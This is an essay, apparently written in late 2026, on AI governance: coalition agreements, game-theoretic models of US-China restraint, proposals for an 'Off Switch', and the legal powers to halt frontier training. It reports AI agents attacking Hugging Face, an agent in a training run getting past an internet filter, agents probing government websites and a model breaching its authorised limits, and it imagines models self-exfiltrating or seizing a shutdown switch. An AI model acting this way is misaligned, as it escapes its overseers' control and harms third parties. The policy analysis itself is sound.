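Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission are expected to sign in November, which would double that number. A government can therefore work with Washington on supply chains and still ask for stricter control of American models.

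Neither text promises access to models or chips. Signing did not exempt Singapore from US chip controls. The next day, the Commerce Department released its new chip rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports that Israeli officials expect a leading role in protecting computing and energy infrastructure, but they did not claim to have secured any right to American technology.

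### Founders and latecomers

The founders of an organisation usually write its rules, and later members have to accept them. China spent 15 years negotiating its entry into the World Trade Organization and took on obligations that the founding members didn't have.

There is little sign so far that states gained an advantage by joining Pax Silica early. KBS World's *تحالف سلاسل التوريد للذكاء الاصطناعي يُؤكد على تعزيز التعاون* reported that the UAE and the Netherlands attended the launch in December 2025 without signing. Eleven months later the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside the founders, apparently on equal terms, as did India and Qatar. Waiting did them no visible harm, probably because the alliance had not yet made any rules without them. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* noted in June 2026 that the alliance still rested on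 declarations of principle.

The State Department has proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security. If one of them draws up a list of sensitive technologies, the list may determine which exports a member is expected to restrict. A country that makes chip materials would want to be taking part in that group by then, which matters much more than when it signs the agreement.

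Definitions matter for the Call too. The Tribune's opinion piece *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing do so through their own channel. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not join the Call. The advice is good, but India could follow it without signing, because all UN members could discuss the proposed institution.

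It is also unclear where that discussion will take place. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because it involved the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 would take it up, as well as the G20 under Britain's presidency in 2027. Britain could therefore have more influence over the result than most of the countries that signed.

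### Bargaining before signing

A state can bargain only while it has something that others need. As with data-centre sites, it has the most leverage before the other side gets what it wants. South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chip materials are valuable to the United States now, but might be less valuable if AI helped American companies make their own.

This is an argument for bargaining early rather than signing early. Japan and South Korea have joined a pledge to protect sensitive technology, and the text includes no specific benefit for them in return. They gave up little, since the pledge is not binding. But if a working group later asks them to restrict particular exports, they should settle what they will get in return, such as a standing licence for named users of American models, before they agree.

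Some critics think Europe has already given away too much. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a translation of an article from the French outlet Mediapart, calls the EU's entry into the initiative in June a form of vassalage. It quotes the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who thinks Washington wants to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to paying customers. "Vassalage" is a strong word for a declaration with no penalties, but a country that rebuilds its ports, power supply and regulations around American AI will find it harder to leave later.

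### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may also find it easier to agree while each of them might still lose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives are feasible only if governments work on them beforehand. For example, a state might be able to choose between a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them. The average outcome is the same, but most people would take the guaranteed 20%.

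A simple utility function shows why. Suppose that the value of a share *x* is its square root, so that each extra slice is worth less than the one before. Then

certain 20%: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

20% chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.2

The guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. With this function, the smallest guaranteed share that a state should accept is the square of its chance of winning.

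| Believed chance of winning everything | Smallest guaranteed share worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% |

If one power has a 60% chance of winning and two others have 20% each, their minimum demands total only 44%. The remaining 56% can be divided so that all three do better than they would by gambling. If the leader's chance rises to 95%, it will demand about 90%, leaving less than 10% to bargain over. This is the best argument for negotiating before a takeoff produces a clear leader.

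The bargain can fail well before then, because it depends on what each side believes. If American officials think they have a 90% chance of winning while Chinese officials put their own chance at 60%, the two will demand 81% and 36%, which add up to 117%. Both sides in a race are often optimistic. The square root may also be the wrong function for how governments value their shares. Doubling a rich country's income matters less than doubling a poor one's, but security works differently, and a government might see little value in a 20% share if a hostile rival held the other 80%.

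Middle powers have little chance of winning the race to superintelligence, so almost any guaranteed share of the benefits would be an improvement for them. For the same reason, a promise to share their own winnings would be worth little to others, so they would have to offer chips, machines, sites or political support instead.

### When mutual restraint is rational

The United States and China could also agree to hold back on frontier AI instead of dividing the gains from it. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether restraint is rational depends on the payoffs, and a small game with invented numbers shows when it is.

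Suppose that winning a race to superintelligence is worth 10 to a government, that losing it costs 10, and that a loss of control over AI costs both governments 100. If both hold back, each gets 0. A government that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *p*:

value of racing alone = (1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 100

If both race, each is equally likely to win, and haste makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. The table gives one government's average payoff.

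| Chance of catastrophe with one racer / two | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% / 5% | 0 | 5.6 | −5 | −13.6 |
| 20% / 25% | 0 | −12 | −25 | −28 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and end up at −5, although both would have preferred 0. Trust doesn't prevent this, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 5.6 by cheating, unless it expected a larger penalty. In many repeated games, fear of later retaliation deters cheating, but a takeoff might not have a later round, because a state that won decisively would have no rival left to fear.

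In the second row, Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds. If its rival holds back, a government does best by holding back too, even without a punishment for cheating. It should still race if it is nearly sure that the rival will, since racing then yields −25 and holding back yields −28. But on these numbers, holding back is the better choice once the government is a little more than 20% confident that its rival will do the same.

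One situation changes to the other when *p* is about 9%. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill humanity by the end of the decade at more than 10%. A government that took this as its own risk of racing would hold back, but only by a small margin, while one that considered such estimates alarmist would race.

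Both governments must also believe that the danger applies to their own projects. American officials might accept that a Chinese project carries a 20% risk but think their own companies are careful enough to reduce it to 4%. They would then see a gain from racing alone, even though they agreed that AI was dangerous. A third developer outside the agreement would also weaken it, because restraint by two powers would no longer keep anyone at 0.

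Middle powers might change beliefs about the risk, though not the value of victory. The independent evaluations in the Call could help if both Washington and Beijing trusted the evaluators. Tests by an American company or a Chinese ministry would persuade the other side less. This gives Singapore, which has signed texts with both European and American partners, a more useful role than its share of world compute suggests.

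### Chips for certified states

A state might regulate AI more willingly if doing so gave it access to advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new International AI Agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and only states with a certificate could import the most advanced chips.

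Under the national rules, companies would at first have to notify their government before a large training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission. They would also have to protect model weights, report how large data centres are used, and pass independent tests before releasing a model. Companies would have the same incentive to take part as states, since a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

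Belfield sees the small number of suppliers as an advantage of AI controls over nuclear controls. Each item subject to nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The argument depends on progress continuing to require ever larger concentrations of chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it.

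The incentive to join is strongest for countries that buy chips and have no frontier developer to regulate. It would be far weaker for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States controls much of the chip supply and would be very unlikely to deny itself chips, while China is building its own chip industry. Certification couldn't make the United States submit to the agency, though it could stop a dangerous project from moving to Brazil or the Gulf.

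For middle powers, the proposal might still be better than the present system, in which the Commerce Department can change its licensing list at short notice. A published standard would let a government earn access by passing a law and hiring inspectors. Much would depend on whether the agency was independent, because an American veto over certificates would roughly preserve the present system.

This is also the clearest case for preparing early. If a country needed a year to pass the law after such an agreement took effect, it would go without new chips for that year, which could be very damaging in a takeoff. But a government that legislates now has to guess the standard it will need to meet. Belfield thinks building these institutions may take years or decades. The United States may also prefer to reward countries for regulating less, since the first working group proposed under the San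 Francisco Declaration is on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

### Reasons to wait

Rules written early may fit the technology badly. For example, the Call's first demand is for mandatory testing before deployment. A law that copied this wording might not cover incidents that happen during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack that helped prompt the Call. Shared incident reports would partly fill this gap.

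Signing the Call doesn't commit anyone to such a law, so this is a reason to work out the details slowly and set a date for revising them. Waiting for the technology to settle is less attractive, because in a takeoff it may not settle until after the important decisions have been made.

A second worry is that an agreement will bind its members but not the leading developers. Canada could impose strict tests on its own developer, Cohere, without affecting a model that OpenAI kept inside its American data centres. Neither of the countries that produce the strongest models has signed the Call.

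A third text partly meets this objection. On 9 November, France and five other governments launched a "Paris call" with AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. As a result, nobody can yet hold the companies to their promises, which go beyond what the governments in the Call can demand of them.

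A binding treaty could protect early members by taking effect only once enough others had joined. For example, it could require that members together hold 90% of the world's AI compute, which would be impossible without both the United States and China. But a treaty with such a condition might never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. Rules that members would want regardless of who else joins, such as reporting incidents to each other, shouldn't have to wait for that condition.

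Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that any global agreement takes years while the companies carry on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws on AI and computer attacks, with fines in the billions or prison for executives. Governments can do this while they negotiate. His point is strongest for the European Commission, which has legal powers over products sold in the EU that most of the Call's other signatories lack. It is weaker for Kenya or Moldova, whose markets are too small for the threat of fines to have much effect on companies in California.

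The hardest problem is that a state with a decisive lead in AI could break its promise to share, and courts or sanctions could do little to stop it. In the square-root example, suppose five equal rivals each promise to give each of the others a fifth of everything if they win. A state that would keep its promise gains from the deal only if it thinks another winner would be more than 31% likely to keep its own. A state that intends to cheat gains from signing whatever it thinks of the others, so signing is poor evidence that a state will keep its promise.

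Partners can reduce this risk by taking some of their share in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier models available to many parties. A winner could still break its word, but its partners would already have their own chips, factories and working models.

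## Keeping the power to slow or halt AI during a takeoff

No agreement now open to states would let anyone stop a training run. In May 2025, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that governments build the ability to do so, which they called an "Off Switch", before deciding whether to use it. The institute later drafted the treaty against superintelligence.

### What an Off Switch consists of

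*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines the off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. Barnett and Scher want governments to use it eventually, because they expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. They argue that people who reject this forecast should also want the option, since a government that can find and stop a dangerous AI project could also use that ability against terrorists.

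The proposal is a research agenda with about 400 questions, so it leaves much of the design open. The table adds plausible American operators and the state of affairs in late 2026.

| Part | What it consists of | Possible operators | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A register of AI chips, checks on what they are doing, several independent ways to shut down a data centre, protection for weights | Data-centre owners, export-control officials, inspectors | Partial records; immature monitoring |
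| Legal | Power to order a company to stop training or running a model, a chain of command, rules for ending the halt | Congress writes the law, the president or an agency uses it, courts review it | No clear American power over training |
| Institutional | Staff who can recognise the danger, emergency plans, contacts abroad | CAISI at first, perhaps an international agency later | Small testing institutes that depend on goodwill |

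Barnett and Scher name three bodies that might control a worldwide switch. The US government could act fastest, but it has no authority over Chinese data centres. The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A coalition could start with whichever states were willing, but it would achieve little without the United States and China.

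The switch could have several levels, and the simplest version would work only inside the United States. In an emergency, officials would first contain the immediate danger, such as a model that had copied itself outside its developer's computers. They would then impose a pause of months or years, followed by a longer moratorium while researchers worked on safety. The switch would also need protection from its operators and from hackers. Barnett and Scher also consider the possibility that an AI system could seize the switch to shut down its rivals.

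The technical part is the least ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compared several plans for restricting AI and found that all need substantial control over compute and most rely on immature technology. It recommends starting with international tracking of chips, which gets harder each year it is delayed.

### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that would make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI. It gives no dates and says that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. But it rates how hard each development would be to reverse and marks which ones can cause others, which suggests a rough order.

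The first group concerns hardware. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easy to find. But smugglers hide some chips, and legal sales are quickly increasing the number of chips in smaller countries. A government could know where 95% of the world's chips were and still miss enough for a dangerous training run. Barnett thinks it would be difficult to gather these chips up again.

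Limits on the size of training runs could also stop working. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. At the higher rate, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22 in under 14 months, compared with about four years at the lower rate. Leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train one model across scattered sites, and governments can't withdraw that knowledge even if they restrict future research.

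The third group begins when somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Eight of the other 14 developments can lead directly to this one, and it can lead to two more: the release of the weights and the spread of a model that runs without human help. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller computers. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival government, because no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Training leaves copies on many machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

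Political obstacles can arise at any time. Voters and businesses may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, and a war between the United States and China would end any talks. Barnett considers some of these obstacles reversible, and notes that job losses or serious misuse could lead the public to support limits.

The evidence is strongest on hardware and on the small number of chips needed to run a model. It is weaker on how close a catastrophically dangerous model is, partly because Barnett's broad definition includes any system that can substantially help to develop a more dangerous one. He treats existing models as safe to keep running, but METR later attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If that counts as substantial help, restricting training alone may already not be enough.

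Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also thinks governments have limited time to act, but concludes that they should ban superintelligence now. In the online magazine Persuasion, he argues that monitoring is possible today because advanced AI needs scarce chips and enormous data centres, but that it may not be possible in a few years.

### Three less drastic plans

In *Radical Optionality*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) call treaties to ban frontier AI unwise and politically hopeless. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They want mandatory reports from developers, outside audits, whistleblower protection, government testing and much better pay for technical staff. The reporting burden can be small. A proposed American rule, abandoned after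 Trump took office, would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months.

Winter and Bullock also want definitions that officials can update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

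The 23 recommendations from the Institute for Progress go further on verification and on competition with China. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and a consortium of government and industry to build and attack prototype monitoring devices. Fist and colleagues say that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology. They think AI could still progress much faster than it does today even if "pacing" moved resources out of the riskiest research.

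The third plan, Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, appeared as a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog and is not the group's official position. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most mental work.) Marsh wants the US government to understand what is happening inside AI companies and to prepare for a deal with China. He proposes a register of AI chips, a joint committee of Congress that could subpoena company leaders and hear classified evidence, and equipment that would limit a data centre to running approved models. Installing and checking that equipment would take a few thousand trained people.

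| Measure | Barnett and Scher | Winter and Bullock | Institute for Progress | Marsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More government insight into companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More technical staff in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking of AI chips | Yes | Not proposed | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger protection of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsure |
| Tighter chip controls on China | A possible measure | Not proposed | Yes | Unsure |
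| Preparing an agreement with China | Yes | Not proposed | Yes | Yes |
| New powers to order a halt | Yes | No | Not proposed | Not proposed |

All four recommend that governments gather more information and employ people who can use it. Even a government that agreed with none of their forecasts could safely start with those two measures.

The disagreement over securing model weights is less obvious. Fist and colleagues want a government data centre that could keep out foreign spy agencies, which would cost $277–345 million at full scale. Marsh worries that very good security would also hide a takeoff from everyone outside, since poor security provides some transparency. Posting inspectors inside the company would partly address this concern, because they could see the work without making the weights easier to steal.

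The plans also conflict over chip exports. Fist and colleagues estimate that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that tighter controls and better protection against copying could extend this to more than two years. That would give the United States more time and a stronger bargaining position. Marsh fears that controls encourage smuggling and push China to build its own chip industry, which would make a later agreement harder to check. A longer lead might also make the United States less interested in a deal. Tighter controls could plausibly make a deal easier or harder to reach, so the case for them depends on whether the United States would use the extra time to negotiate.

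### The powers that exist

The European Union has the strongest written powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model (including through its source code), and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of a model in the EU or have it withdrawn. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

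These powers could keep a dangerous product off the European market, but they would do little about a takeoff inside a Californian company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore keep its strongest model for its own research and sell Europeans a weaker one.

The main American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor might notice that a company had ignored its own safety rules, but could not order the company to stop training.

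### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in late summer 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported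 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

OpenAI alone decided which work to stop and which safeguards would be enough to restart it. No American agency had a clear power to order either pause. The Commerce Department could have restricted foreigners' access to a model, as it did in June, but these were training runs inside an American company. Nobody has tested whether the Defense Production Act could make a company stop work. The EU's powers did not cover unreleased models. Fist and colleagues add that even the new safety laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

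The pauses suggest that a company can stop frontier training for weeks and survive, but they are weak evidence that it would do so if a rival were about to overtake it. A government also could not easily have made the same decision as OpenAI, because it lacked the logs that showed which runs were risky. To be safe, it would have had to order a much broader pause.

### The first month of a suspected takeoff

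Suppose an American company's unreleased model takes a weekend to finish a research project that its staff had planned to spend a month on. The company also calculates that its overall rate of progress has doubled since the spring. The table covers the next 30 days.

| Days | Decision | Who acts | Does the power exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Report the result | The company | No general duty for internal models; CAISI's agreements are voluntary |
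| 2–10 | Check the claim | CAISI and outside evaluators | Only if the company grants access |
| 3–10 | Protect the weights and preserve the logs | The company, with help from the National Security Agency | Mostly voluntary; export law can stop the weights going abroad |
| 10–14 | Stop the riskiest runs | The company, or the president | Clear for the company, not for the president |
| 14–21 | Hold rivals to the same limit | Commerce and Justice departments | No; a joint pause may also need protection from antitrust law |
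| 14–30 | Talk to allies and China | White House | Yes, but without a tested way to prove that American training has stopped |

The company might never share the signal with anyone outside it, but two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would help prevent this. According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act covers internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but rapid progress without an accident might not count as an incident.

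Confirmation is harder to speed up. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar one would finish around day 77. Public tests may also be inconclusive. The Institute for Progress notes that in August, Anthropic's own measurements showed a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up. CAISI staff already working inside the company could do a rougher check within days by giving the model a fresh research problem, interviewing engineers separately and finding out whether the company had simply used more chips.

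Officials would still have to act on a probability. If a halt would avoid a net loss *L* in a real takeoff and would cost *C* in a false alarm, it is worthwhile on average when the chance of a real takeoff exceeds

*C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

With an invented *L* of $500 billion, the required chance varies enormously with the measure.

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | Chance of a real takeoff needed |
|---|---|---|
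| Stop one company's riskiest runs for two weeks | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| Stop all American frontier training for a month | $20 billion | 4% |
| Stop frontier training worldwide for a year | $1 trillion | 67% |

A longer halt might avoid a larger loss, which would lower the last figure. Barnett and Scher think the possible loss is human extinction, so even a small chance of it would justify the longest halt. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so a halt could do far more harm than delaying products. But a two-week pause risks little on either view, and a government could prepare for one without settling the argument.

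Congress would be too slow to grant a missing power during that month. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. The powers to demand a report, enter a company, preserve evidence and order a short halt would therefore all have to exist on day one. The monitoring equipment would also have to be in place by then. Without it, the only way for the United States to prove to China that training had stopped would be to unplug chips that also serve paying customers.

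### Whether emergency powers invite abuse

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a president who can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a company he dislikes. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They argue that good testers and better information protect the public without giving officials much new power over it. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

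Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse an Off Switch, but argue that it is safer than letting one government win the race and impose its terms on everyone else, because many states would control it together under the same rules. This argument is stronger for the international version than for an early American one, which a single president might control. Marsh, who wants more expertise in government, thinks much of the danger of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret.

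If officials have no law designed to slow or halt AI, they may still act under one meant for something else. In June, the Commerce Department had no law for recalling a risky model, so it used export controls and shut out foreigners. But a poorly suited law can help a company challenge the government in court. Anthropic won its case in California partly because the Pentagon had stretched a statute meant for hostile suppliers. It might have lost under a law written to let officials stop AI companies.

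A narrow power would be easier to defend. For example, a law could let the president stop training runs above a stated size for 14 days, if CAISI certified the danger in writing and the order covered every company with a similar model. A court could review the evidence in private, and Congress would have to approve any extension. CAISI would need legal independence from the commerce secretary for its certificate to be credible.

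### Whether a halt hands the lead to a rival

If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers could keep going. Barnett agrees that restraint can't last without international checks, and that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. But Barnett and Scher think a large enough lead would let the United States pause briefly without falling behind. Because pausing would be a sacrifice, it would also be a credible sign that Washington took the danger seriously, which might persuade China to negotiate.

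How long the United States could pause without losing its lead depends on how fast Chinese developers progress. If the lead were eight months, a one-month pause would use up an eighth of it. If Chinese developers were also in a takeoff and moving twice as fast, they would cover the same distance in four months. A one-month pause would then use up a quarter of the lead, and a six-month pause would put them ahead. Theft could end the lead sooner, since Fist and colleagues say that AI companies can't yet protect their model weights from the best-equipped foreign spies.

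Marsh uses the term "burn the lead" for a plan in which the United States uses its lead over China to pause for safety research. He considers this much worse than an agreement, because China might see that the pause was only meant to make an eventual American victory safer, and could respond with sabotage or war. He would start with a modest deal in which each country shares information about its AI progress and lets the other inspect its large data centres. Neither would have to slow down at first, but they would already have working inspections if they later decided to slow down.
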